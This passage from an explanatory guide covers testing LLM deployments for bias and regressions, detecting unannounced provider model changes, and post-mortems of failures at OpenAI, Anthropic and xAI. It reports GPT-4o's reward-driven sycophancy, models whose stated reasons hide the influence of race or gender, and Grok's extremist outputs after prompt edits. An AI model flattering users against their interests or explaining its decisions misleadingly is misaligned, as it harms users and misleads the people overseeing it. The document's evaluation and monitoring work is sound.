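| Gemma-3 12B | 48% | 59% | 67% | 67% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% | 46% | 33% | 33% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to correcting bias. That could explain Mistral's result, where the rate for Black candidates fell to about the rate for white ones. It cannot fully explain Gemma's, where the edit closed the gap but also made the model more lenient, leaving both groups with a higher rate than either had before.

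The method requires access to the model's weights and the software that runs it, because someone has to read and alter the activations while the model is running. A deployer can do this with an open model on its own servers, but a retailer that only exchanges text with a provider cannot. The method also does not guarantee fairness. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that a sensitive attribute can be entangled with information the task needs, and that removing too little of the attribute can give a false sense of protection.

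### Why the stated reasons are weak evidence

Reading a model's explanations can miss its bias. Karvonen and Marks checked Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations in a setting where it was 10 to 11 points more likely to interview Black and female candidates. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but neither race nor gender appeared in any of the explanations.

In one example, the model evaluated the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It described Williams's skills from government work as transferable and recommended an interview. It counted Baker's government background against him and recommended rejection. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

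Comparing the reasons given for paired applications can reveal a bias that doesn't show in the decisions. Mistral-7B denied mortgages at almost the same rate for both kinds of neighbourhood. But among New York applications that it denied in both versions, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons when the neighbourhood was largely Hispanic and 2.6 when it was mostly white.

Requiring a model to give reasons does not reliably remove bias either. In Karvonen and Marks's tests with Meta's description, racial gaps were zero to four points when models gave brief reasons before deciding, but five to eight points when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Tan and colleagues found that asking for reasons slightly increased the average gap between groups, though the gap shrank in some models and grew in others.

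### Checks after a bias repair

The retailer should rerun its counterfactual pairs in the full prompt it uses for customer complaints, including the returns policy, any customer profile and any limit on refunds. Karvonen and Marks's results show that a repair can pass in a bare prompt but fail once a company description is added. If the model gives reasons, the retailer should also compare those across pairs.

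A test of the repair should also cover groups that the repair did not target. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one bias can make others better or worse. A repair for Spanish names could therefore affect customers with Arabic names, or women. A tester can copy the design of *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), which measures bias on nine attributes before and after training the model to remove gender bias.

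Overall decision rates need a separate check, since a gap can close because everyone gets worse treatment. In the earlier example, the sorter offered 80 refunds under English names and 74 under Spanish ones for the same 200 complaints. If an anti-bias instruction changed both figures to 60, the gap would close, but the sorter would offer 20 fewer refunds under English names and 14 fewer under Spanish ones.

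Checking whether those refunds were deserved requires reference answers. If the policy entitles 78 of the 200 customers to a refund, the repaired sorter wrongly refuses at least 18 of them under either name. The hiring studies cannot measure accuracy because they have no reference answers for who deserved an interview, and an exam such as MMLU does not test this kind of decision. A decision can be wrong even when the name has no effect on it, so the retailer should also run the repaired sorter on its ordinary reference set.

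## How can users tell that a provider has changed the model?

In the tests described so far, the retailer knew when its configuration had changed because its own staff made the changes. The provider can also change the model, or the software that runs it, without an announcement. The first thing to check is the model name in the retailer's requests, because some names always refer to the same model and others do not.

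### Aliases, pinned versions and retirement dates

An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to a different model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced the alias chat-latest in May 2026 for a model then used in ChatGPT, and replaced the model behind it in June, August and October. OpenAI recommends other models for finished products. Google has a similar alias, gemini-flash-latest, which moves to each new release after two weeks' notice by email.

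A pinned version is supposed to stay the same, but a model's name does not always show whether it is pinned. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to one fixed model although it contains no date. The similar name claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A deployer therefore has to look up each name in the provider's documentation.

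Pinned versions also expire. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, after which requests to it fail. On 30 September 2026 the company announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it withdrew the model on 30 November. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and possibly only two weeks for previews. But on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions shut down together with the model they are based on.

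A redirected request can go unnoticed, unlike a failed one. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, it began sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A retailer still requesting 3.7 Flash would have kept getting answers, but from 3.8 Flash.

### What pinning leaves open

Even when a name still refers to the same model, only the weights are certain to be unchanged. Anthropic states that the software around a pinned model can change, including the router that assigns requests to servers, the safety filters and the code that selects tokens. It describes the resulting changes in behaviour as occasional and minor, and says such an update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently.

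Some of these changes are improvements. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna received images, three days after releasing the models. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A deployer that recorded its baseline during those three days would be comparing later results with those of a faulty service.

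*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes substitution, in which a provider swaps one model for another, from drift within a single named version. Drift is usually harder to detect because the differences are smaller, but it can still be serious, as it was at Anthropic in 2025.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. None of them involved a new model.

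1. **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, the router sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the fault far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
2. **Corrupted output.** On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on some servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.
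3. **Lost tokens.** At about the same time, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed an old workaround that it thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a fault in a fast method of finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

The faults affected some users more than others. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The router also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than average. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. The third fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could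 work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and first tried changes on a small share of traffic. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and partly because the results were too noisy. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the mixture of symptoms did not suggest a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

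The retailer's reference set would probably have missed the first fault too. The fault affected 0.8% of requests, so a run of 200 complaints would include one or two affected requests on average, and none about 20% of the time. In the worst hour, it would include about 32. If the fault spoiled one in ten of the otherwise correct labels among those 32, the score would fall by about three labels, less than the seven-label spread between the sorter's ordinary runs.

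Anthropic fixed or reversed the faults and said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. A test on a separate, correctly configured server could not have revealed the routing fault.

### Change detection as a hypothesis test

Customers can check the live service themselves by comparing today's outputs with a stored set of earlier ones. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that both sets come from the same probability distribution. The tester measures the gap between the two sets and needs to know how often a gap that large would arise by chance.

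Users can check for a change with a permutation test, which pools the old and new outputs and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups. The p-value is the share of random splits in which the two groups differ at least as much as the actual old and new outputs do.

A test that runs every hour with a 5% significance threshold would produce about 440 false alarms a year, so it needs a much stricter threshold. It also needs to be cheap. DailyBench, a public project that ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

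### Comparing whole responses

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare complete responses. The tester sends about 25 prompts several times each and compares only responses to the same prompt. The similarity of two responses is the number of positions at which they have the same token (or the same character, if the provider returns only text). The distance between the old and new sets is:

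distance = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two old responses match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old and a new response match at only 18. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 18 = 4. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero.

With ten responses per prompt, the test typically detected a change 77% of the time in trials on open models. The changes were watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text, and quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save money. The test also detected further training on computer code, even though its prompts were passages from Wikipedia, so test prompts do not have to resemble the new training material.

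In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single provider. All served versions of Meta's Llama, so the researchers could compare them with the weights Meta had published. Eleven differed from those weights. Each check cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

A large distance did not always mean worse answers. On programming problems, distance explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between versions. For example, one version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote incorrect programs and another produced nonsense, so the distance between them was large although both had very low accuracy.

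### Tracking log probabilities

Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer, usually as natural logarithms, so a token with a probability of 50% has a log probability of −0.69. The probabilities contain far more information than the selected token alone, because they can shift while the answer stays the same.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them as follows:

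1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the top candidates. Repeat this N times.
2. Do the same later. Batching makes the numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so a single pair of requests is not enough.
3. For each token i, average its log probability over the earlier requests, a(i), and over the later ones, b(i). If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response.
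4. Calculate the average gap over all n tokens:

S = [|a(1) − b(1)| + |a(2) − b(2)| + … + |a(n) − b(n)|] / n

5. Use a permutation test to find out how often chance would produce an S at least this large.

For example, if the log probabilities of three tokens change from −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 to −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3, S is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2. Whether that is large depends on how much the endpoint normally varies.

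To compare methods, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters by training the model a little further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that comparing the original with an altered version produces a higher statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5. The costs assume the tester sends each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

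| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Responses of up to 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% intervals for tracking and the algebra test overlap (0.864–0.958 and 0.802–0.944), so tracking's lead in overall accuracy is uncertain, although the saving is not. Tracking was clearly better at finding small changes. It reliably detected the change when the researchers had deleted about one weight in 1,000, whereas the algebra test required them to delete one in 16 and model equality testing required half. All three methods were poor at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that typically makes much smaller changes to a model.

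Chauvin and colleagues then sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. They compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's and raised an alarm only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open models, which users might expect to be stable because their weights are published. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

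There is no list of actual changes to check these alarms against. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm probably came from a harmless change, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to the tokens changed.

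The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, only 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) returned them. OpenAI does not provide them for GPT-6 Astra.

### Inputs where two tokens tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts whose two most likely first output tokens have nearly identical scores.

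The temperature formula shows why border inputs are useful. If two candidate tokens have scores that differ by d, the higher-scoring one has probability 1 / [1 + exp(−d / T)] at temperature T. Suppose a tiny change to the model raises one token's score by 0.01. The table shows how that token's probability changes for a border input, where the two scores were tied, and for an ordinary input, where the token was already ahead by 1.

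| Temperature | Border input | Ordinary input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

At a temperature of 1, thousands of requests could not reliably reveal either change. Near zero, the ordinary input gives the same token before and after the change, but the border input goes from giving two tokens about equally often to almost always giving the same one. Chauvin and colleagues prove in general that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit if the top scores are tied and shrinks to zero if they are not.

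Rounding and batching make exact ties common enough that border inputs are easy to find, although in theory such ties should almost never occur. The tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five of these border inputs as a reference, and later collects three new answers to each to compare with it.

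The difference between old and new answers is half the sum of the absolute changes in each token's frequency. If a prompt used to give "A" and "B" equally often and now gives only "A", the difference is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. If the two answers are still equally likely, three runs of the prompt will all give the same answer a quarter of the time, so a result from one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The same result on all five prompts would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 tests.

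B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models. The closest alternative that also used only output text, model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67 a year. Where a provider returns log probabilities, tracking them costs even less than B3IT.

The researchers also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts and on 76% after 2,000. The figure was 78% when they included endpoints that answered only if the model was allowed to reason first. They tested only cheap endpoints, so the rate for the most expensive models may differ.

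In a separate trial, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

Border inputs for one model are of little use for another, so the tester has to find new ones for each model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint.

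A more serious problem is that providers are removing the temperature setting. Anthropic rejects any value other than the default for Claude 4.7 and later models, and removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its interface. Google began phasing it out in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom values. A deployer that cannot lower the temperature or see log probabilities has to compare whole responses, which costs more.

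### From an alarm to a task test

All three methods detect that something has changed, but they don't show whether the results have become worse. The cause might be new chips, a different model or an edited system prompt, as in the Grok incidents covered in the next section. A tiny change to the weights might shift the response to "x" without changing any complaint labels. If the retailer treated each alarm as a regression, it would spend much of its time investigating harmless updates.

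An alarm can also miss a harmful change. Methods that check only the first token would not detect a change that cuts long replies short. A fault that affects few requests is hard to catch too. At the initial rate of Anthropic's routing fault, a monitor that sends one request an hour would reach a wrong server about once every five days. Even if 16% of requests went wrong all day, the fault would affect only about four of the day's 24 responses, and the day's average might not change enough to trigger the alarm.

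The retailer can therefore use the cheap test to decide when to run the expensive one:

1. When a configuration goes live, run the reference set several times. Store the outputs, the settings and the reference responses for the alarm.
2. Run the alarm every hour or every day, with a strict threshold.
3. If it goes off, repeat it to rule out a passing disturbance. Then run the reference set several times on the live service and compare the results with the stored ones, case by case and by slice.
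4. If the task results are unchanged within the usual noise, record the date and collect new reference responses for the alarm. If they are clearly worse, treat the change as a regression.
5. Run the task test on a schedule as well, for example once a week, and look into any rise in customer complaints even if the alarm has stayed silent.

The retailer also needs to test replacements before the provider retires a model. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. After a retirement or an unannounced change, the retailer can no longer collect answers from the old model. It then has only its stored runs for comparison, which limits how small a difference it can detect.

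## Why did tested changes still fail in public?

Providers also test changes before release, with far more staff and data than the retailer has. But in 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each released changes that made a popular product clearly worse. All three companies' later explanations show a good deal about what their tests covered.

### GPT-4o and flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new version of its GPT-4o model. This version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

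The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and recent data. OpenAI had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

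An invented example shows how this can happen. A user describes a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid or a flattering answer:

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total with the main signal only | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Neither signal has become less accurate, but with equal weights the training favours flattery.

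OpenAI's finished model scored well on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, programming, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Users seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some of the experts who try out each new model said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the experts' unease.

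The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery because people often enjoy being flattered. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on such ratings. A good result therefore partly confirmed that the training had worked, but did not show that the answers were better for users. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

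Accounts differ on what the experts reported. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. According to that report, management went ahead because users of the new version came back more often.

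OpenAI watched early usage for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

The previous version may have had some of the same fault. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, before the update, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. A test that only compares the new version with the old one cannot reveal a fault they share.

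Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is experts' impressions. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it said it would announce even small updates in future.

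### Three faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
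| Limit on the length of messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

All three changes were in the product around the model. They did not affect Anthropic's interface for other developers, so a deployer monitoring a Claude model through that interface would have had no reason to report a problem.

Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic knew about the loss but misjudged how much users would mind it. A slight average loss can also hide a larger one on difficult tasks. Anthropic told users about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most kept the default. It restored high effort as the default after customers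 said they would rather choose a lower setting themselves for simple tasks.

The second change was meant to speed up old sessions. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer back to it. Anthropic's servers also store recently processed text temporarily, which makes the next request cheaper. If a user returns after more than an hour, that text is gone and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to remove the old reasoning once at that point, to shorten the conversation.

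Because of a programming error, Claude Code kept removing the model's earlier reasoning with every later request in the session. The model could continue working, but it had less and less record of why it had made earlier edits, and it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the altered requests also stopped matching the stored text, which would explain why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

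The error passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A tester who starts a fresh session for each case, which is good practice when comparing prompts, would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the error in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later had its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the error when given all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

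The third change resembles the retailer's request for shorter replies. Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect with a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line.

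Anthropic does not give the size of that test or its usual variation between runs. If the drop was three percentage points and 12% of the results changed, a paired comparison would need about 1,050 cases to detect it reliably (7.85 × 0.12 / 0.03²). When engineers check many tests, one may show a drop by chance, but the same test is less likely to drop by chance in both models. A real drop is also plausible because Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems.

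Anthropic credits users, especially those who sent reproducible examples, with making it possible to find the faults. It began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline.

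Many customers were angry about the delay. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises the company for taking seven weeks to explain what was happening. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

One user's analysis provides some independent evidence. Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 stored sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit the causes Anthropic identified, but they cannot show how much each fault contributed.

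InfoQ also relays a Reddit user's report that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. InfoQ treats the success of that user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the workaround targeted five behaviours at once.

Anthropic announced several new controls:

- It will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue to measure the effect of each line.
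- It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and has told its developers to restrict model-specific changes to the intended model.
- More of its staff will use exactly the same build as the public.
- Its code-review tool will be able to read related code.
- Any change that might make the model less capable will go through a wider set of tests, a waiting period and a gradual release.

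### Grok's system prompts

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It replies publicly to posts that mention it on Musk's social network, X, so thousands of people can see a fault within hours. In 2025, changes to its system prompt caused three incidents.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin saying that an employee made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin said the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. According to eWeek, code reviewers had missed the edit.

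Early on 14 May, someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot on X, and it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists examples, including questions about a baseball player's salary and a television company's name changes. New York Times reporter Aric Toler first documented the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI had reversed the edit by the next day. It said its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

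In these two incidents, xAI failed to control who could change the prompt. It has not described any tests that either edit passed. After the May incident, the company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It repeated one phrase associated with neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). In a July 2025 statement on X, xAI blamed an update to the code that runs before a post reaches the model. From about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, this code added old instructions to the prompt.

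xAI removed parts of the added text experimentally to find out which lines were responsible. It identified three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. Together they led Grok to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the old instructions and tested the repaired bot on simulations of the conversations that had gone wrong.

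xAI says that it tests each new model by itself and then again as part of the bot, with the bot's prompt and tools and a range of simulated users. Such tests cannot reveal the effect of text that other code adds to the prompt later. xAI does not say whether anyone tested the update of 7 July.

Another instruction may have contributed. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) points to an update from the preceding weekend, which told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI also removed that line on 8 July. The timing fits xAI's explanation somewhat better, because the worst posts came after the Monday night update. But both sets of instructions were in place on Tuesday, and xAI has not published results that separate their effects.

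Publishing prompts helped in February, when users read the prompt and spotted the edit. It could not help in July because, as Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the line about political correctness had never appeared in xAI's published prompts, which the company updated by hand. He suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

By November 2025, xAI's public collection also included text that the company inserts before requests from outside developers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Developers who build on Grok may therefore be using instructions they did not write. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps, while OpenAI, Google and Meta published none for their most advanced systems.

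Grok kept failing after the July incident. A week later, Grok 4 could respond to a question about its surname by searching the web, finding jokes about "MechaHitler" and giving that as its name. When asked for an opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt and published the edit (Willison, 2025). In March 2026, X investigated racist posts by the bot (OECD, *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts*, 2026). In August, Grok gave some users gibberish, which xAI called a temporary bug (OECD, *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users*, 2026). In November, Virginia and Oregon sued over sexualised images that Grok had allegedly generated despite promised safety measures (Puri, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*, 2026). Such failures are not necessarily regressions, because a system may have had the same weakness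 all along.

### How the causes differ

More test cases would have helped with only some of these faults. The table pairs each cause with a check that might have exposed it.

| Cause | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| No test measured the property | GPT-4o's flattery | Give the model users with bad plans or false beliefs, and score undue agreement |
| The test set was too narrow | Claude Code's length limit | Compare the prompt with and without the line on many kinds of task |
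| Tests did not match public use | Claude Code's lost reasoning | Resume an idle session in the public build and continue for several turns |
| Changes affected one another | GPT-4o's reward signals | Test the exact combination that will go live |
| An edit avoided effective review | Grok's prompt in February and May | Block any prompt change that a second person has not approved |
| Other code altered the prompt | Grok in July | Compare the full text that the live model receives with the approved prompt |
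| The company misjudged an acceptable loss | Claude Code's default effort | Try the new default on a small group of users first |

An interaction between changes made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but not for sycophancy. Anthropic says the length limit in Claude Code also caused damage in combination with other prompt changes. The tests of that combination were too narrow. In the lost reasoning case, an unrelated change hid the fault from the people looking for it.

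The retailer's two-line edit could fail in similar ways. The reference set covers only the labels, so it would not reveal that the shorter replies had become rude. And if any employee can edit the live prompt, even a perfect reference set will not help unless someone runs it.

### What the companies' accounts leave out

Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which have an interest in how the public understands their failures. In a letter to members of Congress, xAI's head of legal affairs called the July incident "a bug, plain and simple" and said the underlying model was unaffected, according to Jewish Insider. Representative Tom Suozzi, who had led the request for answers, called the response thorough. But Senator Rosen's office says xAI answered none of the questions sent to it in a separate bipartisan letter.

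Some evidence also suggests that the published prompts did not explain all of Grok's behaviour. The Decoder describes tests in April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. xAI may have used other controls, such as further training, but the tests cannot establish this.

Companies also rarely publish the failures they catch before release, so the public incidents show how tests can fail but not how often they do. Three public failures could mean that the tests caught 97 of 100 harmful changes, or that there were only three harmful changes and the tests missed them all.

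Faults that nobody notices are also missing from the record. A programmer watching Claude Code can step in when it forgets what it was doing. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ points out that in an automated process, the damage may not show until three tasks later.

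## What should be done when a test fails?

When a test exposes a fault, the retailer has to protect its customers before it knows the cause, and then find a repair that doesn't break something else. Suppose its two-line edit went live on Monday 2 November 2026 because the total score had risen. Staff didn't compare the results by language until Thursday morning, when they saw that six of the 20 Spanish test complaints had gone from right to wrong.

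| Step | Decision | Support for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Is the fault real, and does it lie in the configuration? | Experiments on noise and a company case study |
| Rank | How soon must someone act? | Practice only |
| Contain | Which stopgap protects customers? | Practice, plus EU law for high-risk systems |
| Find the cause | Which change, or combination of changes, is responsible? | Experiments |
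| Repair and verify | Does the repair work on cases its author has not seen? | Experiments |
| Release in stages | Should the release continue, pause or go back? | Practice only |
| Correct and record | Which customers need a new decision? | Practice and a tribunal ruling |

There is little evidence for the procedure as a whole. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists playbooks for security incidents involving AI as work for organisations to do. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified 6,893 records of AI incidents from three public databases. Depending on the database, 30–43% of the records mention an investigation, 20–25% a restriction on the system or its use, and 13–16% compensation or another financial or market measure. These figures describe what news articles reported and cannot show whether the measures worked.

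### Confirm the failure

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that a failed test can reflect a real defect, an accident of sampling, a condition in the test environment or some mixture of these. The retailer therefore reruns the six complaints five times with each prompt, old and new. It needs both because a complaint that was always a near-tie will get mixed labels from both prompts. The old prompt gives the right label in 29 of 30 runs and the new prompt in two of 30, so sampling does not explain the failures.

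The reference answers could still be wrong. A Spanish-speaking colleague labels the six complaints again without seeing the earlier labels, and gets the same answers. Checking reference answers can change a result substantially. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at IBM in which several models failed on the same questions about supplied documents. The researchers took this as a sign that the test was faulty. After they re-examined the reference answers and brought the judge model's marks closer to those of experts, the measured correctness of one model rose from 0.74 to 0.90, and the other three models gained 14 to 16 points. The paper does not show how much of the gain came from each change. Shared failures are only a hint that a test is faulty, since some questions are hard for every model.

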